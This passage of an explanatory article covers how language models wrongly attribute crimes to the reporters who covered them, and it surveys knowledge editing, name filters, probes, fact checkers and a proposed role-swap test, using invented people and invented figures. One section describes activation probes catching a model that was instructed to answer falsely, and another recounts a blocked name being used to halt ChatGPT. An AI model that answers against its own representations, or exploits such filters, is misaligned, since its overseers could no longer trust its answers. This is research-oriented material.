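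The contradiction disappears when we separate the order of retrieval from the roles in the relation. "Quill reported on Renn" can be reordered as "Renn was the subject of Quill's reports" and remain true, but "Renn reported on Quill" is false because it swaps the roles. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that swapping the two ends of an ordinary sentence usually changes its meaning.

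Suppose a model has learned about the two people only from the sentence "Mara Quill reported on Tobias Renn". The table shows what it could retrieve under each of three ways of storing the link. A dash means it has nothing to retrieve and must decline or guess.

| Question | Correct answer | One-way link with the relation | Two-way link without the relation | One-way link without the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
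| Whom did Quill report on? | Renn | Renn | Renn | Renn |
| Who reported on Renn? | Quill | – | Quill | – |
| Who reported on Quill? | Nobody | – | Renn (false) | Renn (false) |
| Whom did Renn report on? | Nobody | – | Quill (false) | – |

The results from Berglund and colleagues count against the two-way link, but they don't show which kind of one-way link the models learned, because the researchers didn't ask questions that swapped the roles. Adding "not" hardly changed the answers of models trained on Narrative text about invented countries, which suggests that links without a relation exist. Referencing text improved both the models' answers to reversed questions and their response to "not", so better training may reduce both problems.

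A one-way link from "Quill" to "fraud" would produce false accusations mainly when the question contains her name. The cases of Bernklau and Hood fit this pattern, but Schaake's fits less well because BlenderBot supplied her name itself. Even the cases that fit are weak evidence, because people look up names far more often than they ask a chatbot to name a criminal.

The reversal curse could also contribute by keeping a model from recalling the fact that would clear someone. Newspapers often put a person's role before the name, as in "whistleblower Brian Hood" or "court reporter Mara Quill", and describe the crime afterwards. A model trained on such text would learn to link "whistleblower" to "Hood" and "Hood" to "bribery", but not "Hood" back to "whistleblower". Inconsistency would have the same effect, because the model would learn Hood's role while predicting his name but need it while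 reading his name. To test this, researchers could train one model on "court reporter Mara Quill" and another on "Mara Quill, a court reporter", in otherwise identical articles. The first model should attribute the crimes to her more often.

Entanglement is a less likely cause of Quill's problem. It is strongest between people whose names overlap, so it better explains why a model would merge namesakes such as the two Maras than why it would confuse Quill with Renn. Articles that mention both Quill and Renn might increase the overlap between their vectors, but Wang and Sun didn't test this.

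The reversal curse alone can't explain a false accusation. It leaves the right answer no more probable than a random one, but Copilot attributed the details of particular defendants to Bernklau. Something else must make the false answer probable, such as a strong association between the reporter's name and the crime.

Remedies for the reversal curse could even make role confusion worse. In the one-layer diffusion model that Jeon and colleagues analysed, a visible name B adds this amount to the score of a hidden name A:

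support for A = attention to B × stored link from B to A

The stored link is the same wherever B appears in the sentence. Training a model to predict "Quill" in "[hidden] reported on Renn" therefore strengthens a link from Renn to Quill, which also raises Quill's score in "Renn reported on [hidden]", where she is the wrong answer. Jeon and colleagues warn of this "over-reversal" but didn't measure it. Larger models have more layers for telling the two sentences apart.

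Training on reversed text carries a similar risk, because it would teach a model to get from "fraud" to "Quill" as well as from "Quill" to "fraud". Researchers could measure this by training models on Quill's articles with and without reversed copies, then asking all four questions in the table and "Who committed the fraud?" If the reversed copies helped a model name Quill as the reporter but also led it to name her as the fraudster, they would have improved its recall of her name without teaching it which role she played.

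## Editing a model to remove a false association

Retraining a large model to correct one statement about one person is expensive. Knowledge editing, a cheaper alternative, changes a small part of a trained model's weights. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes three standard tests of an edit. Reliability means the model gives the new answer to the edited question, and generalizability means it also does so when the question is reworded. Locality, or specificity, means its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

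### Finding a fact and overwriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for the activations that a correct answer depends on, using a form of patching called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
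2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the probability recovers, that activation carried information the model needed.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about an entity when the model processes the end of the entity's name.

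Each feed-forward layer contains a table of weights, *W*, that turns an input vector into an output vector. The researchers treated this table as a store of keys and values. The key, *k*, represents a name, and the value, *v*, represents what the model has stored about it, so *Wk* ≈ *v*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes the key for "Space Needle", *k*\*, by averaging over short random texts that end with the name.
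2. It searches for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. It changes the weights so that *k*\* retrieves *v*\*:

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The term *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the layer currently returns. *C* summarises the keys the layer receives when the model reads Wikipedia, and including it limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for those keys. "Rank-one" means that the change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

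The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*. The layer's output for it changes by *s* · (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where

*s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*

For the Space Needle, *s* is 1. A name with an *s* of 0.1 would receive a tenth of the change, and a name with an *s* of 0 would receive none. Because the key doesn't include the relation, the layer returns the new value whenever a text mentions the Space Needle, even in a question about its height or architect.

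Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the prompt. For similar entities that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. In GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning inserted the false answers just as reliably, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar entities in only 10.3 percent of cases, down from 83 percent.

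An edit can also lead the model to make up further facts. When the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in the model, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, its successor, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Other methods, including MEND and KE, train a second network to predict the weight changes, according to the overview in *EvoEdit* (2025). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

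### When an edit spreads to other names

CounterFact's questions about similar entities don't mention the edited entity, but the new value is present only when a text mentions that entity. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) therefore tested texts that mention both. In one example, they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such side effects "loud facts".

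CounterFact+ measures the problem by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt about a similar entity. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The original test uses the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is", and CounterFact+ puts the false statement about Darrieux before it. The right answer is French in both tests. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited one.

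| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, question alone | GPT-2 XL, after the edited statement | GPT-J, question alone | GPT-J, after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |

The unedited models also did worse on the new test, possibly because they tend to repeat words that have just appeared, such as "English". The edited models are therefore best compared with the unedited ones on the same prompts. By that comparison, ROME lowered GPT-J's score by 4 points when the question stood alone and by 30 points when the edited statement came first. For GPT-2 XL, the drops were 2 and 38 points. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, lowered scores less on the new test, but its edits carry over poorly to reworded questions.

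These scores compare only two words, so they miss other changes. The Louvre edit, for example, also made "Vatican" more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary:

divergence = Σ P(word) · log(P(word) / P\*(word))

P is the probability before the edit and P\* is the probability after it. If the edit changes nothing, the divergence is 0. In GPT-J, putting the edited statement first made the divergence about 5 times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for constrained fine-tuning.

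This is very close to role confusion, since the model uses a fact about one entity to answer a question about another in the same text. A well-intentioned correction could therefore harm Mara Quill. Suppose a developer inserts the true fact that Tobias Renn was convicted of fraud, and a user then mentions his conviction and asks about Quill's. If the edit spreads as it did in these tests, the model will be more likely to answer "fraud" for her than before the correction.

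This probably happens because the edited activation at "Louvre" carries a strong signal for "Rome", which attention heads copy to the end of the text whatever the question is. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test this explanation, but researchers could do so by preventing the last token from attending to "Louvre" and checking whether the model's answer about Obama's birthplace returned to normal. They could also use prompts that mention the Louvre but not Rome, since CounterFact+ always supplies both the edited name and the new answer. The largest model in the study had 6 billion parameters, and there were weak signs that larger models were less affected.

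### Where to make the change

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing is a good way to choose which layer to edit when changing an individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, edited each fact at various layers, and compared how strong the tracing result was at each layer with how well the edit there worked.

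The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. ROME worked well at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little information about the fact.

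Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply, so a successful edit at some layer is poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. A developer could apparently suppress the accusation against Quill without finding where the model stores it. The original association might remain in other layers and influence the answer to a question that the edit doesn't cover. Tracing is still useful, because it helped to show that the last token of the name is a good place to edit.

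### Removing a conviction

Moving the Space Needle replaces one city with another. "Mara Quill was convicted of" has no true ending of the usual kind, because no crime fits. A good repair would have to satisfy all the rows in this table:

| Prompt | Right answer after the repair |
|---|---|
| Mara Quill was convicted of | No crime |
| Mara Quill went to prison for | No crime |
| Mara Quill reported on | Fraud |
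| Tobias Renn was convicted of | Fraud |
| The person convicted of the fraud was | Renn |

One approach is to lower the probability of the old answer without choosing a new one. Hase and colleagues called this "fact erasure" and used it, for example, to make "Spain" less likely as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. Tracing again helped little in choosing which layer to edit. Their main score measured how far the old answer's probability fell, not which answer replaced it.

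When an edit removes a false accusation, what replaces it matters a great deal. In the earlier example with invented logits, "fraud" had a probability of 82 percent after "Mara Quill was convicted of", and murder, journalism and theft shared the rest. If an edit removed "fraud" completely and left the other logits unchanged, murder would rise to 38 percent and theft to 23 percent. The model would still complete the sentence with a crime about 62 percent of the time, and the most likely crime would be more serious than fraud.

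A developer could instead insert "nothing" as the new value. But ROME would attach that value to Quill's name, so it would also be present when someone asked what she reported on. ROME protects the model's predictions after "Mara Quill is a", and a developer could add "Mara Quill reported on" to that safeguard, but people can ask about her work in many other ways. If the accusation comes from a general association between her name and fraud, the developer would be trying to weaken the same association that lets the model answer the third question correctly.

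*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) uses the relation as the key instead of the name, and makes the change in the fifth layer. Editing "was convicted of" this way would leave "reported on" unchanged, but the question about Renn also uses "was convicted of", so the edit could remove the conviction from the model's answers about both Renn and Quill. The false statement depends on both the name and the relation, and each key represents only one of them.

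One edit is also unlikely to be enough. According to Meng and colleagues, ROME's edits work in only one direction, so correcting "Mara Quill was convicted of" would not correct an answer that names Quill as the person convicted. Edits to correct other false claims about her would use the same key, and a layer can return only one value for each key, so the edits could conflict. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites work on such conflicts in MEMIT.

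The second row of the table should follow from the first, since a person without a conviction would not have gone to prison for one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether editing methods update such related facts and found that they often fail to. A model might therefore stop describing Quill as a convicted fraudster but still describe her years in prison. Edits can also change unrelated facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which may connect facts that people would consider separate.

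### Tests closer to real use

Editing methods often score above 95 percent on their own benchmarks. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six of them to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B. With one edit at a time, the edited models answered correctly only 38.5 percent of the time on average. The figure was 58.5 percent for ROME and 61.1 percent for the best method, a kind of simple fine-tuning.

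Two features of the older tests accounted for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tests supply the correct tokens as the model writes. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. Second, the tests cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. In one case the correct answer was "April 1st" and the edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which the older tests would have counted as a success.

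For a false accusation, the cut-off could hide the error the edit was meant to remove. An answer that begins "Mara Quill is a court reporter" would pass even if it continued "who was convicted of fraud". When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B finish its answers, ROME's success rate on questions without added instructions fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent.

A company would also have to correct false associations about many people, and new complaints would keep arriving. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models, then tested them. ROME's success rate was 0.1 percent. The fine-tuning method did best, at 40.5 percent, but the average across all six methods was only 9.3 percent. The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge, and on average the models answered only 21.3 percent of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory, left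 unrelated answers intact, but only about 2 percent of its edits worked. Making the edits in batches helped MEMIT, but no method reached a 30 percent success rate after 1,000 edits in the batch tests on Llama 3 8B.

These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and newer methods may do better. *EtCon* (2025) adds a consolidation stage after the edit and uses the stricter kind of test, with another model judging the full answer.

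Tests of side effects have their own problems. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examined 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard test set, and found that Llama 3 8B's knowledge matched the expected answer for only about a third of them before any editing. If a model was already wrong, a wrong answer after the edit doesn't show that the edit caused damage. The questions can also be too unrelated to the edit to reveal damage. One question in Yang and colleagues' test set is about when a clock tower in London was built, and a model could still answer it correctly after an edit erased the fact that Quill had reported on fraud.

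### Deletions and a fixed reply at Microsoft

Microsoft has not said publicly that it edited any weights for Martin Bernklau. It told The Register only that it had taken "appropriate and immediate action". A successful edit would have lasted until Microsoft replaced the model, but the accusations returned to Copilot after three days, which fits better with a temporary filter or a change in the search results. If Copilot was misreading Bernklau's articles through Bing, editing the weights might not have helped, because the next search could return the same articles.

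Bernklau later told The Register that Copilot seemed to have blocked his name completely, but that its behaviour had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months. The fixed reply that Thorne describes in Nieman Lab was in place by September 2024. The Decoder received a similar answer that drew on news coverage, so some of these replies may have been ordinary search answers. Asking the same question several times would help tell them apart, since a fixed reply should keep the same wording. Either kind of answer is better for Bernklau than being accused, but both repeat the accusation to people who may never have heard it.

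Thorne argues that a permanent solution would require removing Bernklau's byline from his articles. That would break the link between him and the crimes before the next model was trained, but it would also erase the record that he reported on them.

### Blocked names in ChatGPT

OpenAI used a blunter method for Brian Hood. By mid-2023, ChatGPT would stop working whenever a conversation involved his name. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that interrupts the model's output. In late 2024, users found that the filter also covered the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, as well as David Faber, Guido Scorza and, for a time, David Mayer. In tests by 404 Media, typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat.

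The reasons for most of the blocks are uncertain. Ars Technica infers that they followed complaints about false statements, as in Hood's case. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this speculation and notes that Zittrain had made no complaint. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to delete what ChatGPT held about him, and Techdirt suspects that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

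A name filter reliably prevents the accusation within ChatGPT, but it also blocks every true statement about the person. ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery. Heise online reports that OpenAI has acknowledged this limitation, saying that a block would cover all information about the person, not just the false information. The filter also affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

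Other people can exploit such a filter. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image with "David Mayer" in barely legible type could stop a chat. A website owner could also have used a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing a page. The AI Incident Database's *Brian Hood* page lists the filter as a separate incident, alongside the original accusation.

The blocks had no effect on OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build products on its models. This suggests that the blocks were part of ChatGPT's software and that the model's weights still contained whatever had led to the false statements. An app built on the same model could have continued to generate false accusations against Hood.

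Blocks and fixed replies also protect only people whose names a company has added. Ars Technica found that "Mark Walters" did not trigger the filter, although Walters was suing OpenAI at the time. Bernklau asked Copilot about a criminal judge he knew in Tübingen. The judge had recently convicted a psychotherapist of sexual abuse, and Bernklau told The Register that Copilot named the judge as the offender.

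## Detecting role confusion and training against it

Edits and name filters protect one person at a time, usually after that person has complained. Developers could find the error earlier by examining a model's activations as it processes text, testing it on articles where they know who did what, or comparing its answers with the sources for those answers. They could also change its training to make the error less common.

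### Reading statements from activations

An ordinary probe detects one piece of information, such as whether a text mentions Peru. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, combined several probes to recover whole statements such as *LivesIn(Greg, Peru)*. They used Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and short texts that gave each of two people a country, a job and a favourite food. The method has three steps:

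1. Four probes search the text for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each compares the activation at every token with a typical activation for each word on its list. It reports the closest match, or nothing if no match is close enough.
2. For each country, job or food, the method calculates how strongly the model has bound it to each name.
3. It pairs the word with the highest-scoring name and outputs a statement.

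The second step relies on binding IDs. An earlier technique could swap two people's binding IDs but couldn't show which part of the activation held them. To find that part, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the IDs, which left the model guessing between two countries. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country, made together, would make the right answer more likely again. This gave them 50 directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. When they swapped two people's values along these directions, the model swapped the people's countries in its answers.

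The method scores a name and an attribute by their binding similarity:

similarity = Σ *s*ᵢ² · *n*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the values of the name and the attribute along direction *i*, and *s*ᵢ is larger for directions that affect binding more. The score is high when the two values have the same sign along the directions that affect binding most.

The researchers tested the probes on simple template sentences, on stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model a direct question about each fact. The table shows how often each method got all six statements about a text right. It also shows the overlap, which is the number of statements in both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. A method that gets five statements right and one wrong has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

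| Text | All six right, probes | All six right, questions | Overlap, probes | Overlap, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Story | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Some of the probes' errors came from the first step. In the Spanish stories, the food probe found the right foods only 58 percent of the time.

Asking the model questions works at least as well as using probes when it answers honestly, so probes are most useful when it doesn't. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, the model answered every question correctly for only 7 percent of the texts. The probes still recovered all six statements for 98 percent.

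### When the answer contradicts the text

A test of gender bias is closer to role confusion because a common association conflicts with what the text states. In one example, a nurse is in Singapore and a CEO is in Canada, and the person in Singapore is described as male and the person in Canada as female. The researchers asked the model for the CEO's gender and checked whether the activation at "CEO" was more strongly bound to "male" or "female".

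Dai and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 by reading the entity numbers in their table-like code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50 percent. The first two rows are estimated from a chart.

| Method | Text fits the stereotype | Text contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 100 | 56 |
| Binding similarity, from Feng and colleagues | 93 | 83 |
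| Entity numbers, from Dai and colleagues | 95 | 94 |

When the text contradicted the stereotype, the model's answers were barely better than guesses, although its activations usually held the right pairing. Feng and colleagues concluded that the bias affected both how the model bound the words and how it later used the result. The newer figures suggest that the bias affected binding less than they thought, and that the older probe missed some correct pairings.

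A model might misread an article about Quill in the same way. It could correctly bind "convicted" to Renn but still answer "Quill" because it has learned to associate her name with fraud. If so, a probe could detect that the answer doesn't match the model's internal representation of who was convicted.

The probes from 2024 couldn't give that warning, because they infer the relation from the type of word instead of detecting it. A country always means "lives in" and a job always means "works as". But a person can commit, report or suffer fraud, and a probe that detected only a link between Quill and fraud would be correct even if Quill had merely reported the fraud. A usable monitor would also have to distinguish what is true from what is only mentioned. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* makes a similar distinction for objects in boxes, using one set of probes for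 whether a text has mentioned an object and another for whether the object is in a particular box.

The probes are also unreliable on complicated sentences. Feng and colleagues tried texts that introduced two friends by name, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right for only 44 percent of these texts, while random pairing would be expected to get 25 percent. In most of the failures, they assigned both countries to the same person. Binding similarity also didn't clearly separate the second and third people in a text about three, and a trial report can easily name more than three people.

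Probes by themselves also show only correlations, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Exchanging values along the 50 directions provides causal evidence for binding in simple texts, but any new probe for crimes would need a similar intervention.

### Probes for who did what

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for the roles that the earlier probes had left out. They tested three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. They independently varied who performed the action and who came first, so word order didn't reveal a person's role. A linear probe identified the role from the full activation at the end of a sentence 97.5 to 98.9 percent of the time.

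Denning and colleagues had found much weaker signs of roles in older models, where most classifiers scored below 60 percent. One difference is that they tested their classifiers on new sentence forms, whereas these probes had already trained on sentences about the same two people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28 percent, well below chance. They attribute the reversal to how they set up the probe. At the token for the person, accuracy on new pairs was 59 to 64 percent. A probe trained on doctors and nurses would therefore be unreliable for reporters and fraudsters.

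Dawlah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a simpler monitor could work. Researchers had recently described a small part of the activation, called the workspace, that they could translate directly into a list of words. Dawlah and colleagues could identify roles from the workspace only 57 to 59 percent of the time, no better than from a random part of the same size. A monitor that displayed the list might show "Quill", "Renn", "fraud" and "report" without revealing who committed the fraud.

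The workspace matters for roles in at least one model. When the researchers removed its ten most active directions at the person's token in Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on role questions fell from 99 to 74 percent. Removing ten random directions did little damage. They found no comparable damage limited to role questions in the other two models.

### A test with the roles swapped

Probes require access to a model's activations, but anyone can test a chatbot by asking it about articles they made up. A researcher could write 400 short crime stories about invented people. Each would name a reporter, an offender and someone unconnected to the crime, such as the winner of a baking contest in another item on the same page. Software would assign the names at random so that no name was more likely than another to belong to the offender.

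A test for role confusion would use two versions of each story. For example, in the first version, Mara Quill reports on a trial in which the court convicts Tobias Renn. In the second, Quill and Renn swap places and everything else stays the same. The researcher would ask about both versions, "Was Mara Quill convicted of a crime?" The right answer is "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. A chatbot that never accused anyone would answer correctly for the first version but fail the second.

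The bystander is the control. If the model accuses bystanders as often as reporters, it is linking the crime to anyone named nearby, whether or not they reported on it. If it accuses reporters more often, something about their role in the text adds to the error. The order of the names should vary independently of the roles, as in the study by Dawlah and colleagues.

The researcher should also vary the wording of the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that disappear when someone rephrases the question from those that recur in every wording. The researcher could ask each question in five ways and count an accusation only if it appeared in at least three of the five answers.

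To separate the effect of reading an article in the prompt from the effect of training on it, the researcher would run an open model with and without the article in the prompt, both before and after fine-tuning the model on the articles. The two versions of a story contradict each other, so the researcher would fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each version. The table gives invented results for the first version, in which every accusation is false.

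| Fine-tuned on the articles? | Article in the prompt? | Reporters accused | Bystanders accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| No | Yes | 36 of 400 (9%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Yes | No | 88 of 400 (22%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Yes | Yes | 48 of 400 (12%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |

The first row measures pure invention, because the model has never encountered these people. The second row measures reading errors. With 36 errors in 400 stories, the uncertainty is:

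- standard error = √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 0.0143
- 95 percent confidence interval = 9 ± 1.96 × 1.43, or about 6.2 to 11.8 percent

The comparison with bystanders has to allow for the fact that both answers concern the same stories. Suppose the model accused both people in 5 stories, only the reporter in 31 and only the bystander in 7. The calculation is then:

- difference = (31 − 7) / 400 = 6 percentage points
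- standard error = √(31 + 7 − 24²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.0151
- 95 percent confidence interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 1.51, or about 3 to 9 points

This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model would be making a mistake about reporters in particular.

In the third row, the model answers only from memory of the articles and accuses reporters more than twice as often as it did when reading them. The 10 percent rate for bystanders suggests that some of these errors come from co-occurrence alone. In the last row, supplying the article corrects many of the memory errors, but the model still makes more errors than it did before fine-tuning.

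The swapped version shows whether the model can recognise a real conviction. If the model answered "yes" for 376 of the 400 offenders (94 percent), poor understanding of the stories alone wouldn't explain its errors about reporters. If it recognised only 60 percent of offenders, a low rate of false accusations would be less impressive.

A good commercial model might make no errors in 400 stories, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75 percent, at the same level of confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 stories without an error.

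Some stories should copy the features of the real cases. The researcher could remove the offender's name, as German newspapers do, or mention Quill only in a credit line without a verb. If false accusations became much more common when Quill's was the only full name in the text, that would support the explanation that the model names her because no other name is available. The researcher could test these versions on ChatGPT or Copilot, since the test doesn't require fine-tuning.

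### Checking answers against their sources

When an answer draws on a known page, software can split the answer into separate claims and check each one against the page. Quill's article doesn't support the claim that a court convicted her, so a good checker should reject that claim.

A simple checker looks for names or numbers in the answer that are missing from the source. It would miss role confusion, because Quill's name and the word "fraud" both appear in her articles. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024) found that new names accounted for only 5 percent of the errors that contradicted the source, although the sample contained just 34 faulty outputs. On the journalists' queries in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, NotebookLM made errors in 13 percent of its responses and ChatGPT and Gemini in 40 percent, mostly unsupported interpretation,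 not invented names or wrong numbers.

Newer checkers are designed to identify more kinds of error. *InFi-Check* (2026) covers errors in which one entity is swapped for another, and links each summary to the exact sentences that support it. These links could help Quill, because a checker that had to quote a sentence saying she was convicted wouldn't find one in an accurate article. It might still wrongly accept a sentence about Renn's conviction.

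The categories in these systems are often too broad to measure role confusion. *HAD* (2025), a set of models trained to detect errors, puts confusion between people in the same category as mistakes about time periods and causes. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) lists misattribution among the errors that detectors miss, but this category covers both applying facts about one entity to another and naming the wrong passage as a source. A detector's score on either category would therefore be a poor measure of how often it would catch a model mistaking a reporter for the subject of the report.

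Two studies of general fact-checking suggest that errors arise both in finding evidence and in judging it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given the right evidence than when given search results. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 62 errors made with a preselected set of evidence and found that the checker had all the evidence it needed in 56 of them. With the full collections of evidence, this was true of only 20 of 90 errors, and most of the others occurred because the search didn't supply the needed evidence.

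The first situation is more like an AI Overview, where the software already has the page. The main risk is that the checker misreads the page as the original model did. Developers could measure this with the role-swap stories by giving the checker the claim "Mara Quill was convicted of fraud" and asking whether each version supports it. The checker should reject the claim for the first version and accept it for the second. Developers could also test whether the checker fails on the same stories as the chatbot, because a checker that shares the chatbot's errors adds little protection.

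### Tracing an error to the training text

If a model accuses Quill from memory, a developer may want to know which training texts led to the accusation. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, developed a method for this that starts from a few wrong outputs and a corrected version of each:

1. Train one copy of the model briefly on the corrected outputs.
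2. Train another copy briefly on the wrong outputs.
3. Measure how well each copy predicts every text in the original training set.
4. Treat a text as suspect if the corrected copy predicts it much worse than the other copy does.
5. Train a classifier on the 500 most and 500 least suspect texts, and use it to search the whole set.

Comparing wrong and corrected outputs is especially important for role confusion. An article by Quill may make both "Quill reported on fraud" and "Quill committed fraud" more likely, since they share most of their words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the article raises the score of the true sentence by 1.5 and that of the false one by 0.8. If we measured only the false sentence, the article would seem to cause the error. The contrast is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the article favours the true sentence over the false one. A badly formatted list that raised the false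 sentence's score by 0.4 and the true one's by 0.1 would have a contrast of +0.3 and be a more likely cause of the error.

To test the method, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in a set of news summaries, for example by replacing "England" with "China" in 2,383 of them. For each kind of error, they then used five faulty outputs to search for the planted texts. On a scale where 100 means every planted text ranks above every other text, their method scored 93. An ordinary word search scored 13, and an established tracing method called TracIn scored 3.

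The researchers also applied the method to real summaries from *The New York Times*. At first, 18.05 percent of the model's summaries named a person who wasn't in the article. The researchers used 20 of these errors to find 50,000 suspect training examples, then removed those examples and retrained the model, which lowered the rate to 5.24 percent. The retrained model's summaries were slightly less similar to human-written ones.

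These errors differ from role confusion because the training summaries contained names that weren't in the articles, so removing the faulty summaries helped. Quill's articles are accurate, and removing them would also remove the information that she reported on the trial. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less useful when the training text is clean and the model has learned a misleading pattern from it. A developer could still use the method to decide which articles to rewrite, perhaps as Referencing text.

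*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended tracing to a much larger training set, tracing the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters to a collection of more than 160 billion tokens. Its method was better than word search at finding the passages that had influenced an answer, but worse at finding passages that stated a fact. Someone investigating an accusation needs the passages that influenced the answer, because there may be no text that states the accusation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds exact matches between a model's answer and its training text, so it might find Quill's articles without showing whether they caused the error.

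### Training on pairs with swapped roles

The stories from the role-swap test could also serve as training material. The model would see both versions of a story and learn to give a different answer for each. Because the two versions contain the same words, the model could not tell them apart by which words appear.

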